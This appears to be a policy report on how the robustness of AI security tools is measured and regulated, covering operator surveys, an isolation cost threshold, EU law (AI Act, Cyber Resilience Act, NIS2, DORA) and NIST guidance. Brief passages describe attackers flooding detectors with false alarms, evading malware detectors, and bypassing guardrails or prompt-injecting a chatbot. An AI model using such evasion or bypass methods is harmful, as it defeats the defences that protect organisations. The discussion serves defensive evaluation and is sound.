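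Preferring full automation, relying on it and trusting AI tools are different things. Someone who wants AI and people to work together, as 47% of respondents did, may trust the AI a great deal.

*Cobalt study says automated AI tests miss key flaws* (Salivio, 2026) reports a survey of 455 security professionals at organisations with more than 500 employees, including a small number of Cobalt's customers. Support for full automation fell from 29% to 9%, but the share who favoured automated testing for low-risk systems rose by 22 points to 47%. Respondents seem to be deciding where automation belongs more than losing trust in it generally. In the same survey, 78% of teams said automated scanners had missed a critical weakness, but a single miss was enough for a team to answer yes.

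Cobalt sells testing by human experts. Synack, which sells testing by AI agents under human oversight, reports in *The New Standard* that 87% of security leaders have high or complete trust in such agents. Each company's result suits its business, but both could be accurate, because a leader can trust an agent's ability and still want a person to check its findings. Pentest-Tools.com's *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026), a survey of 158 practitioners who all use AI-assisted tools, found that they trust the output only as far as they can verify it.

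None of these surveys is about automated defences. A defence that misses an attack may let an intruder in, whereas a weakness that a testing tool misses is left for the next test.

### What operators let AI do without approval

Darktrace, which sells AI that can act by itself, asked about automated defences in *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The survey covered more than 1,500 people, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Only 14% said that AI in their security centre could act independently, including by taking some remediation actions. Another 70% said it could act with human approval, and 13% said it only made recommendations.

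Among chief information security officers, 18% said their AI could act alone, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Darktrace suspects that executives overestimate what their organisations have deployed, but the gap may also arise because the executives and analysts work for different organisations.

The share of organisations that let machine learning act without approval is almost certainly higher than the reported 14%. Ordinary endpoint products quarantine files and mail filters discard messages without human approval. Respondents probably had newer tools in mind, and no longer think of a malware detector as an AI making decisions.

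Operators are also cautious with older tools. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, only 17% of organisations automatically block attacks with their web application firewalls, which screen traffic to websites. Yet 73% said they would probably adopt a tool that reliably blocked attacks with few false alarms. Fear of disrupting the business was one of the main obstacles, so better evidence about false alarms might persuade some organisations to automate more.

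For the field study *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues built an AI assistant for a university's security centre, where two of them had joined as analysts. The assistant gathers evidence about an alert and drafts a report, but it can't change anything on the network. Six experienced analysts chose to use it on 108 alerts. They kept at least some of its text in 91% of cases, but agreed with its verdict in only 67% and kept its recommended action in 69%. In the other 34 cases they removed the recommended action, and they never added a stronger one.

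The analysts often had good reasons to overrule the assistant. It labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved a service that lets people reach their own computers from the internet. Students often use this service, but the assistant lacked that information. Nobody independently checked who was right, so the study measures how often the analysts and the assistant agreed rather than how accurate either was. By assuming that use of the service was harmless, the analysts might also miss an intruder who used it.

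Analysts became much more willing to use the assistant once it attached screenshots of the pages it had consulted. The screenshots helped them confirm that it hadn't invented the evidence, but the assistant could still draw a wrong conclusion from a real page. In one case it looked up a piece of malware that the alert mentioned only as background, then reported it as though it were on the machine.

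For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners at 17 organisations, mostly in Western Europe, between January 2025 and April 2026. The practitioners rated over-reliance as the worst of five risks of language models, and only a minority would let a model make decisions alone. One of that minority was a security chief at a company with more than 150,000 employees, which already used a language model to triage cases where one account logs in from two distant places too quickly for anyone to have travelled between them.

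Most of the practitioners wanted language models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. Since attacks are rare, this could greatly lengthen the queue of alerts. The practitioners said time pressure was one reason analysts accept a model's answer without checking it, so the extra alerts could make over-reliance worse.

### When should a tool isolate a machine by itself?

Whether to isolate a machine automatically depends on three quantities:

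- p is the chance that the alarm is real.
- D is the cost of isolating a healthy machine.
- L is the loss that isolation averts if the attack is real.

Isolating the machine has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D, because it wastes money only when the alarm is false. Leaving it connected has an expected cost of p × L. Isolation is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × D, which rearranges to:

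p > D/(D + L)

If D is $20,000 and L is $500,000, the threshold is 20,000 ÷ 520,000, or about 3.8%. At p = 4%, 96 of every 100 isolations would be of healthy machines, but isolating would still cost slightly less on average, at $19,200 per alarm compared with $20,000 for not isolating. The detector from the earlier base-rate example would reach the threshold only if its false-positive rate fell by about three quarters.

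The threshold varies enormously with the machine and with how fast people can respond. These figures are invented:

| Situation | D | L | Isolate if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare laptop | $500 | $500,000 | 0.1% |
| Workstation in the example | $20,000 | $500,000 | 3.8% |
| Same workstation, with an analyst ready to act within minutes | $20,000 | $100,000 | 16.7% |
| Server that runs a factory | $2,000,000 | $500,000 | 80% |

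L is smaller in the third row because the analyst would prevent most of the damage anyway. L measures only the extra loss from waiting, not the total loss from an attack.

Practitioners who disagree about automation may have different machines in mind, and both sides could be right. An analyst whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed said that wrongly locking an account is "not a big deal" because an administrator can unlock it the next day. A manager in the same study worried about a model isolating a critical server.

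L is hard to estimate. IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million, but most intrusions on a single machine would probably never cost that much. An L of $500,000 is reasonable if about one in ten intrusions would lead to a breach of average cost. If all of them did, the threshold for the workstation would fall to 0.4%.

By this reasoning, the 99% precision that Microsoft sets for Defender's isolations is very cautious. A threshold of p = 99% would be right only if a wrong isolation cost 99 times as much as the loss a correct one averts. But Microsoft doesn't know its many customers' costs, and analysts can handle the less certain cases. The formula also treats each alarm separately, whereas isolating fifty machines at once might stop a company's work and cost far more than fifty times D.

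### How attackers make the measured chance misleading

Operators usually estimate p, the probability that an alarm is real, from past alarms, and attackers can influence which alarms occur. Suppose the detector raises 100 alarms in a month and ten are real, so p is 10%. Isolating the machine after every alarm wastes $1.8 million on the 90 false alarms but averts $5 million in losses.

Now an attacker provokes another 400 false alarms. Only ten of the 500 alarms are real, so p is 2%, below the threshold. If the tool keeps using the old estimate of p, its isolations will cost $9.8 million and avert $5 million in losses. If the operator turns off automatic isolation, the attacker can move through the network more freely, which may have been the attacker's aim. A limit on isolations per hour reduces the cost, but an attacker could trigger enough false alarms to reach the limit before starting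 the real attack.

Evasion causes a different error. If attackers learn to evade the detector half the time, five of the ten attacks raise no alarm. The detector now raises 95 alarms, of which five are real, so p is about 5.3%. Isolating a machine after an alarm is still the correct decision under the formula, but the company loses $2.5 million a month to the five missed attacks, which the formula does not count.

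An attacker may succeed despite triggering an alarm. Suppose a tool ignores low-scoring alarms because only 1% of them have been real. An attacker who makes an intrusion look only slightly suspicious will get a low score and be left alone. The 1% rate was accurate for past alarms, but it doesn't apply when an attacker has deliberately kept the score low.

To allow for this, an operator can have a red team try to trigger false alarms and evade detection, then see how much the estimates change. The operator should also keep a separate estimate of how many attacks the tool misses, because that number cannot be worked out from p.

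### What operators use instead of an accepted test

**Local trials.** An operator can run a new tool in monitoring mode, where it records what it would have done, and compare its decisions with those of analysts. This is the best way to learn the false-positive rate, because a company produces plenty of its own harmless activity. The detection rate is harder to measure because the trial may include few real attacks. If five occur and the tool catches all five, its true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 55%. The operator also learns little about how the tool handles adaptive attackers unless it hires testers to act as them.

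Many organisations start with a tool that only recommends actions and give it more autonomy later. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes levels of autonomy. At the first level, an analyst must approve every isolation. At the second, the AI carries out some predefined responses itself, but an analyst confirms the moderately risky ones. At the fourth, it manages recovery from start to finish while people supervise.

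This limits the harm from early mistakes, but "as trust builds" is a poor rule for moving to the next level. Six quiet months may only mean that nobody attacked. Approval can also become a formality. A manager told Thurner and colleagues that people stop reviewing a model's work once it has been right for a while. Operators would do better to require the tool to pass a staged attack before it moves up a level, and to move it back down if it fails one later. They can also move a tool up a level for laptops without doing so for servers.

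A product's reputation among other customers is a useful guide to whether it crashes computers or interrupts work. It is a much weaker guide to missed attacks, since customers may never discover them or may keep quiet about them. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) also reports that AI tools for finding weaknesses in software rarely flagged the same ones, so a buyer who picks one on reputation may miss much of what another would find.

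A buyer can ask for a contract that includes the right to attack the product in a trial, notice before the vendor changes the underlying model, and a way to switch off automatic actions immediately. These terms help the operator gather evidence and keep control. Compensation is less helpful because software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at roughly the fees paid, which may be far less than the cost of a breach.

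**Insurance.** Cyber insurance can pay for some of the damage when a defence fails, so insurers have a financial reason to find out which defences work. They often ask whether a company has endpoint protection, which is much easier to check than whether the product withstands an adaptive attacker. Their claims records could eventually show which products fail more often, but companies that buy better products may also be more careful in other ways. Insurers also face a risk when many customers use the same product, because an attacker who finds one weakness could cause losses at all of them. For a hospital that can't treat patients, a payout isn't enough, because it also needs its systems restored.

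### The Collective Cyber Defense letter

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 organisations published an open letter calling for faster work on defences against AI-enabled attacks. Welch (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Over 100 Tech Companies Call for Collective Action* that the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft. The number of signatories later passed 200. The signatories ask security companies to measure progress by how many organisations are protected, how quickly attacks are contained, and whether fixes work.

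In *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire*, Smith (2026) agrees with the letter's warning but points out that the letter has no deadlines, budgets or measurable targets, so nobody could show that the initiative had failed. He also notes that several signatories sell AI defences to the companies they are urging to spend more.

Smith suggests that buyers use the letter when they renew contracts. They could ask a vendor for its median time to contain an attack, the time within which it contains 95% of attacks, and the number of fixes that failed when it retested them. This is a good use of the letter because a vendor that signed it would struggle to call the questions unreasonable.

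However, targets alone wouldn't make the three measures a test of robustness. Suppose ten similar attacks hit each of two products. Product A contains all ten in a median of 20 minutes. Product B contains the five easiest in two minutes and misses the rest. If the vendors count only the attacks they contained, Product B looks ten times faster. Counting protected organisations has a similar flaw, because the count can include organisations whose product attackers know how to evade. Checking whether fixes work comes closest to a robustness test, provided the tester tries new variations of the attack and not just the old one.

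### Do bad products drive out good ones?

The economist George Akerlof argued in 1970 that if buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, the good ones may disappear from the market. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore applied the argument to software security in 2006. Suppose half the products in a market are worth $100,000 to a buyer and cost $80,000 to supply, and the other half are worth $20,000 and cost $10,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $60,000. Vendors of the better products lose money at that price and leave, and buyers who realise this will then pay only $20,000.

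Some evidence suggests that buyers of security products have this problem. Darktrace doubts that decision-makers understand AI well enough to judge vendors' claims, and AI tools for software weaknesses disagree with one another, which shows how hard it can be to tell which one is right. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* that Cobalt found 86% of organisations deploy vendors' tools without proof of security testing. That figure covers software in general, and Cobalt sells this kind of testing.

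Buyers also seem to care about quality and to think they can recognise some of it. *AI security drives demand for faster pentesting models* (Tarre, 2026) reports another Cobalt survey, of 150 senior security leaders, in which 40% said they would consider changing their testing provider to get better work. Saying so is easier than switching, but vendors also pay to enter independent tests, which would make little sense if buyers ignored the results. And the market for security products is large and growing, so the most extreme version of Akerlof's argument clearly doesn't apply.

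A narrower version of the argument is more plausible. Vendors have good reason to improve false alarms, speed and ease of use, because buyers can observe them. A vendor that spends heavily on resistance to an adaptive attacker may get few extra sales, since buyers can't readily observe it. The Hacker News' *Quality Isn’t The Main Worry About AI Pentesting* (2026) reports a survey of 500 leaders by the security company Intruder, in which buyers of AI penetration testing worried more about data privacy and the safety of live systems than about quality. This fits the narrower argument, but those buyers may instead have been satisfied with the quality.

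None of this evidence shows that more robust products lose customers. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to compare the sales and robustness of many products, using a test that measures robustness the same way for all of them.

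## What evidence does European Union law require?

European Union law could require vendors to measure robustness, which buyers can't observe, but it doesn't do so for most AI security tools. The AI Act requires some AI systems to withstand deliberate attacks, but it leaves out most security tools. The Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly all of them, but it mainly regulates how hard the tools themselves are to break into. NIS2 and DORA apply to the organisations that use the tools.

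### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024 and puts most of its duties on makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a safety function in a medical device. The main rule, given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, is that these systems must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and keep it throughout their lifecycle.

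The Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than security researchers do. In Article 15(4) it means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, for instance with a backup system. Article 15(5) treats deliberate attacks as a matter of cybersecurity and requires measures "where appropriate" against evasion, tampering with training data and several other kinds of attack. A maker who tests a system only with missing data and power cuts therefore has evidence of robustness in the Act's sense, but no evidence of how the system performs against an adaptive attacker.

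A laboratory can't test a product against the word "appropriate". Article 15(2) tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but it doesn't oblige anyone to create or use one. It also refers to accuracy, robustness and other performance metrics without mentioning cybersecurity, so a benchmark that includes no attacks would fit the wording. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's rules on both subjects.

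Buyers may benefit more from the duty to disclose results. Makers of high-risk systems must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and, under Article 13, the levels of robustness and cybersecurity they have tested. Under the European Commission's *Recital 74*, this information should be easy to understand and not misleading. But makers choose the metrics and the attacks, so the figures for rival products could be impossible to compare, as happened with the perfect scores in MITRE's test. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist, includes a yes-or-no item on whether the maker has completed and recorded robustness test reports, which a maker could truthfully answer yes to even if the results were very poor.

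### Which automated defences are high-risk?

A system is high-risk if it serves one of the purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, or if it is part of a product that certain EU safety laws regulate and meets further conditions.

Annex III includes AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water or electricity. Recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, which rules out an intrusion detector that only protects a power grid from cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, follow the recital. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) lists some of the guidelines' examples. AI that guards the physical perimeter of electricity infrastructure is high-risk, as is AI that looks for anomalies in load distribution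 or shutdown procedures, but AI that monitors the grid's network for cyberattacks is not.

The guidelines separate these cases according to whether a system directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. That is a poor guide to how much harm a failure could do. In December 2015, intruders broke into the networks of Ukrainian power companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers by operating the grid controls remotely. A better argument for the exclusion is that other EU laws already cover network security, and that a heavy approval procedure could delay updates to tools that need them every week.

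The exclusion also depends on a tool's purpose, regardless of what its mistakes could do. An automated defence that wrongly disconnected a grid controller might interrupt the power supply, but it would still be excluded as a cybersecurity tool.

Recitals explain a law but can't override its articles, which leaves some doubt. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act, adding that AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety "shall qualify as safety components". Taken alone, this wording could include a detector whose failure would let an intruder cut off a hospital's electricity. That interpretation will probably not prevail, because lawmakers wrote the sentence to limit a new exemption for convenience and efficiency tools, and they left recital 55 unchanged.

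The European Commission reads recital 55 as applying only to critical infrastructure, so in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, a cybersecurity component can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property. For example, an infusion pump might have an AI component that blocks suspicious commands. The patient could get an overdose if the component accepts a forged command, or no drug at all if it blocks a genuine one. Under the guidelines, false negatives and false positives both count as failures, but the danger must be more than theoretical. The pump must also need a conformity assessment by an outside body, as infusion pumps generally do.

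Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes an earlier, broader Commission position, which covered AI cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices. Under the narrower rules in the July amendment, a product no longer meets the conditions for being high-risk if it needs an outside assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, so a home router with an AI firewall will usually not be high-risk. The list of product laws also omits the Cyber Resilience Act, so an ordinary firewall doesn't become high-risk just because that law requires an outside assessment.

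Tools that look for dishonest employees may fall under Annex III, which covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate the behaviour of people at work. A detector that flags odd network traffic is probably not covered, but a product that scores each employee's likelihood of leaking data may well be. If so, its maker would have to meet Article 15 for that product because of the risk to employees' rights, but not for its malware detector.

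### What the law requires of guardrails

A guardrail can become part of the evidence for a high-risk system, even though it is not high-risk by itself. For example, a company that builds a chatbot to screen job applicants may rely on a guardrail bought from a supplier to resist prompt injection. Article 25(4), which the European Union also revised in July, requires a written agreement in which the supplier commits to provide the information and technical access the company needs to comply. The company could use these to run its own attacks on the guardrail. The duty doesn't apply to free, open-source guardrails unless they are general-purpose AI models.

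Article 55 separately requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. This is the Act's most explicit requirement for adversarial testing. However, it applies to the model and its large-scale risks, so a company that sells only guardrails doesn't have to meet it.

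Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban can cover a system even if its maker never intended this use, provided such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals list guardrails among these safeguards. Makers must allow for foreseeable attempts to bypass them that don't require significant technical changes to the system.

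European Union law comes close to requiring robustness against an adaptive attacker. The contestants Nasr and colleagues recruited needed only a web browser, and an authority could reasonably call such attacks foreseeable. But lawmakers did not specify how many attempts a guardrail should withstand or what attack success rate is too high. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the forbidden output, and the maker can choose how to demonstrate this.

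### When the rules apply

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The July amendment postponed them, partly because the standards were late.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 17 January 2025 | DORA, for banks and other financial firms |
| 11 September 2026 | The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting |
| 2 December 2026 | The AI Act's ban on generating the intimate and abusive material described above |
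| 2 December 2027 | Article 15, for systems listed in Annex III |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties in the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15, for AI in regulated products |

Machinery is an exception because the July amendment removed it from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must add similar requirements to the separate machinery law by August 2028.

A maker that sells at least one unit of a model before the deadline can also keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change to the design. This rule suits products such as lifts, whose designs change less often, better than security software. Some malware detectors need retraining every month, and it's unclear under the amendment whether retraining counts as a significant change.

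### How a standard could make "appropriate" checkable

A harmonised standard is supposed to supply the detail that Article 15 lacks. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write one. National standards bodies comment and vote on the draft, and the Commission then decides whether to cite the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, a product that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Makers may take another approach, but they then have to justify it.

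If a standard required 1,000 tries by an attacker who knows the product's design and allowed at most 20 successes, "appropriate" would have a definite meaning that a laboratory could check. If the standard instead required makers to choose relevant attacks and set a suitable limit, one maker could allow 20 successes and another 300, and both could claim the presumption of conformity.

The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, appears to leave much of this to the maker. Its introduction, scope, definitions and table of contents are public, but its testing clauses are not free to read. DIN, the German standards body, sells the draft from €149.80, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The table of contents, given in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is promising because it lists separate clauses on identifying relevant attacks, designing and running the tests,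 the attacker's assumed knowledge, red-team testing, the events that trigger testing, and acceptance criteria. These are most of what an evaluation protocol has to specify.

The clause on acceptance criteria must be short, however, because it shares a page with four other headings. The standard also has to cover every kind of high-risk system, from exam-marking software to medical devices. It is hard to imagine a numerical pass mark that would suit them all, so the clause more likely governs how makers set and record their own criteria. The draft has no normative references, meaning it makes no other document compulsory, so a maker can follow it without using any outside test method or published collection of attacks.

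The CEN-CENELEC draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" compared with a typical one. This definition fits security tools badly because malware authors don't have to keep their changes small. The draft's broader definition of "model evasion" would include large changes, but a maker who tested only small ones could miss the attacks that matter most.

#### Objective criteria and alternative measures

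According to its scope, prEN 18282 provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. But one principle in its introduction allows makers to use "alternative measures" when a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if they can justify these measures in the technical documentation.

These two provisions can be compatible. Training on examples of attacks may work for one detector and ruin the accuracy of another, so a rigid list of techniques would be a mistake. If the alternative had to pass the same test, the criteria would still be objective. The problem arises if a maker can also replace the test. A maker might argue that hiring skilled attackers to test every release is not reasonably attainable, and offer monitoring after sale instead. It could at least make this argument, because the draft's definition of a measure includes organisational actions.

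The outcome would then depend on who reads the justification. The maker assesses conformity alone for most systems in Annex III, and biometric systems are the only ones there that might need an outside body. An unconvincing justification could therefore go without outside review until an authority asked for it, possibly after an attack.

#### Where the standards stand

On 7 May 2026, CEN-CENELEC opened the enquiry on prEN 18282, in which national bodies comment and vote on the draft. Germany's public comment period ended on 15 July, and the planned publication date is 12 January 2027. Once published, the standard will create a presumption of conformity only if the Commission also cites it in the Official Journal. Makers of systems that aren't high-risk can use it voluntarily, so a buyer could ask a firewall vendor to follow it and show the test results.

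The companion standard, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness and was still in preparation in mid-2026. Because the Act treats deliberate attacks as a cybersecurity matter, evidence about evasion will depend mostly on prEN 18282.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, also passed in 2024, covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. It puts some security products in stricter classes because other systems depend on them.

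| Product | Class | How the maker shows compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Software that finds, removes or quarantines malware | Important, class I | Self-assessment if the maker fully applies a harmonised standard, an official EU specification or a suitable EU certification scheme; otherwise an outside body |
| Systems that collect and analyse security events | Important, class I | The same |
| Firewalls, intrusion detection and intrusion prevention systems | Important, class II | An outside body, or a certificate under a suitable EU scheme |
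| Most other software | Default | Self-assessment |

A product's core function determines its class. An endpoint product that both quarantines malware and blocks intrusions could be hard to classify, and its class could determine whether anyone outside the company examines it. A triage agent built into a system for analysing security events would normally have the same class as that system. An agent sold only as a cloud service may fall outside the Act.

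Whatever the class, the requirements mainly concern the product's own security. Makers must ship it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, and protect it against unauthorised access. They must also keep a list of its software components and provide security updates, usually for at least five years.

Imagine two intrusion-prevention systems. Product A has no flaw that would let an intruder take control of it, but it stops only 10% of attacks. Product B stops 95% of them, but every unit has the same default password. Product B would fail the Act's requirements because of the password. The Act sets no minimum detection rate for Product A to meet, although a buyer might reasonably prefer fixing Product B's password to relying on Product A.

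The Act can reasonably be read as reaching further. It defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and a detector that one trick can fool arguably has such a weakness. After Skylight Cyber found the change that got most malware past Cylance's detector in 2019, the CERT Coordination Center, an American body that publicises software flaws, issued a vulnerability note about it. If criminals used a similar trick today, the detector's maker might have to report it to the authorities within 24 hours and fix it.

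That argument works for a single weakness that defeats a product generally. It can't plausibly extend to every malicious file a detector misses, because vendors would then have to file reports constantly. The Act doesn't define the boundary between the two cases. Even on the broad reading, the duty to fix known weaknesses doesn't require a maker to pay a skilled team to look for new ones with a stated budget, and a vendor that searches less will know of fewer weaknesses.

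### One product under both laws

Take a hypothetical intrusion-prevention system that uses machine learning to block connections without human approval. Its maker sells it to power companies.

Under the AI Act, the product is not high-risk as long as its sole purpose is cybersecurity. That could change if the maker adds a feature that watches load distribution for signs of instability and advertises it for keeping the grid safe. Going by the examples in the draft guidelines, that feature would make the product high-risk if the customer is officially a "critical entity". The algorithm may be almost the same, but the product would have a new intended purpose, which the maker determines through the instructions and sales materials.

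The Cyber Resilience Act applies either way. The product is in class II, so from December 2027 an outside body will have to assess it unless the maker uses a suitable EU certificate.

| Evidence | Ordinary version, AI Act | Version that also monitors grid safety, AI Act | Either version, Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to intruders taking over the product | None | Required | Required |
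| Security updates and handling of flaws | None | Partly, through lifecycle duties | Required |
| Detection rate and false-positive rate | None | Accuracy figures required, but the maker chooses the metrics | None |
| Resistance to evasion | None | Measures required, with no set test | Arguably required for known weaknesses |
| Minimum score against an adaptive attacker | None | None | None |
| Outside assessment | None | None under the AI Act's own procedure | Required, mainly of the product's own security |

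Under Article 42(3) of the AI Act, added in July, a high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. One condition is that the maker's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires. The outside body assessing the grid-safety version might therefore look at evasion. It would still have to decide which attacks to try and how many may succeed, so two bodies could reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

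For the ordinary version of the product, neither law requires anyone to measure how often an attacker who adapts to it gets through. The maker also does not have to report how many harmless connections the product blocks, or repeat such measurements when it replaces the model. A power company that wants these figures has to ask for them in its contract or produce them itself.

In July the European Union also told the Commission to request standards that help makers comply with the AI Act and certain other product laws together. The request covers only product laws listed in the AI Act, and the Cyber Resilience Act is not on that list, so it offers little to most makers of AI security tools.

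### What operators must show under NIS2

NIS2, a directive from 2022, applies mostly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, transport and digital services. They must take appropriate and proportionate security measures, including procedures for assessing whether those measures work. They must also consider the quality of their suppliers' products. After a significant incident, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

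An operator that relies on an automated defence therefore needs some evidence that the defence works. It could show the results of a local trial, a review of closed alerts or a staged attack, but NIS2 doesn't specify which of these is enough. An operator could also cite a year without a serious incident as evidence, even if it had never faced a skilled attacker.

A 2024 implementing regulation sets more detailed rules for cloud providers, data centres, managed security services and some other digital businesses. They must automate their monitoring where feasible and run it in a way that minimises both false positives and false negatives, though these aims conflict for a given detector. A supervisor therefore has good reason to ask for both error rates, but the rule provides no way to decide whether they are acceptable.

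An operator must judge whether its tools work, but the vendor has no general duty to supply the figures needed to do so. Large companies can demand those figures, or test the product by attacking it in a trial. A small water utility usually can't do either, even though it may run the same product.

### What banks must show under DORA

For banks and other financial firms, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) largely replaces NIS2. It requires them to detect anomalous activity promptly, set alert thresholds and test their detection mechanisms regularly. They must test systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year.

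Authorities also select some firms for threat-led penetration testing, which normally takes place at least every three years. A red team studies the groups likely to attack the firm, then attacks the firm's live systems for at least twelve weeks without most of the firm's security staff knowing. The team can change its methods when something blocks it. This is the closest that EU law comes to requiring a test against an adaptive attacker, and it is far more realistic than replaying recorded traffic.

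The result applies to one bank, though, and not to the products it uses. If the red team gets past an intrusion detector, the reason might be the model, a badly chosen threshold or an analyst who closed the alert. If the team fails, it may have spent most of its time on another route. The authority attests that the bank carried out the test properly, not that its defences passed. The findings stay confidential, so another bank about to buy the same detector can't learn from them.

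DORA's provision for pooled testing could reduce this waste. When testing a technology supplier for one bank might harm the supplier's other customers, the supplier can arrange a pooled test that involves several financial firms. If a security vendor took part, its customers could share the cost of testing the same product against a serious attack. The customers would still need to agree on the attacker's budget and what result would be acceptable.

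### EU certification

The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 lets the EU create voluntary certification schemes with three assurance levels: basic, substantial and high. At the high level, evaluators must use penetration testing to assess resistance to skilled attackers. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system with a certificate from a recognised scheme can be presumed to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers it. Certification under a scheme that tested for evasion could therefore be a way to meet part of the AI Act without new legislation.

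The first scheme, EUCC, builds on the Common Criteria system for certifying technology products. An EUCC certificate for a firewall could cover access control and secure updates but not how well the firewall's machine-learning model recognises attacks. A buyer would have to check exactly what the evaluators examined.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, concluded in a 2023 study, *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, that general standards for information security and quality management help with many AI security risks if organisations get guidance on applying them to AI. But it warned that some of the technology was too immature for full standards. The later retests of language-model defences support that warning.

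In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act. It would let organisations certify their overall security as well as individual products and services, and would set a default of twelve months for developing a new certification scheme. EUCC took more than four years from the Commission's request to its adoption. Twelve months might be realistic for a scheme that adapts an established test, but AI security tools don't have one. ENISA would first have to find enough agreement on the attacks, the level of effort and the pass mark.

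## What evidence do American and British authorities ask for?

American and British authorities mostly ask organisations to follow a sensible process, and much of their guidance is voluntary. They are firmer in requiring that companies be able to support their advertising claims and that some banks and military systems undergo supervised attacks. None of these rules sets a minimum score that an AI security tool must reach against an adaptive attacker.

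### What NIST's documents offer

NIST's main final document on attacks on machine learning is its taxonomy, whose latest final edition dates from March 2025. Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026 and will take comments until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks on AI agents, according to NIST (2026). NIST's newer documents use "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI" because an executive order in September told federal agencies to do so.

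In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues call published results on defences "routinely incomparable" because researchers use different assumptions and methods. They want anyone who proposes a defence to try hard to break it first, but acknowledge that many evaluations are weak because this is slow and difficult. They also want researchers to measure accuracy and robustness together. Suppose one detector catches 95% of ordinary malware and 40% of malware adapted to evade it, while another catches 85% and 60%. Neither is better on both measures, so a buyer has to decide which matters more.

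The taxonomy also discusses theoretical limits. It cites a result that detecting manipulated inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly, so a vendor can't easily make up for a weak detector by adding a second one that looks for tampering. Another result, which resembles NIST's 2026 proof about guardrails, is that if a model has any chance of behaving badly, some prompt can make it do so. Vassilev and colleagues still recommend testing, because it can put attacks beyond the resources of many attackers, but they advise organisations to consider other protections as well.

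NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), applies the agency's general security framework to AI and deals more directly with automated defences. Its "Defend" part covers tools that sort alerts or lock down systems during an attack. It advises organisations to keep evaluating whether these tools are "sufficiently mature for their needs". A small organisation would need someone else's test results to follow this advice.

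NIST is also adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, and in January it published an outline for predictive AI, the category that includes most detectors (NIST, 2026). The proposed controls include threat modelling and penetration testing. NIST also expects organisations not to deploy models "unless they meet the organization-defined quality metrics". An organisation would therefore need an acceptance criterion, but could set it as low as it liked. NIST suggests measuring resilience against "known attack types", which would leave out any new attack an adaptive attacker devises. The outline's two worked examples are predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants, so a security team would have to work out for itself how to apply the controls to a malware detector.

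| NIST document | Status in late 2026 | What it says about testing | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy of attacks, 2025 edition | Final | Developers should try to break their own defences | None |
| Taxonomy of attacks, 2026 edition | Draft, open for comment | Adds more on AI agents | None expected, as it is a taxonomy |
| Cybersecurity profile for AI | Preliminary draft, comments under review | Organisations should judge whether tools are mature enough | None |
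| Security controls for AI | In development, with completion planned for 2027 | Threat modelling, penetration testing and quality metrics | Each organisation sets its own |

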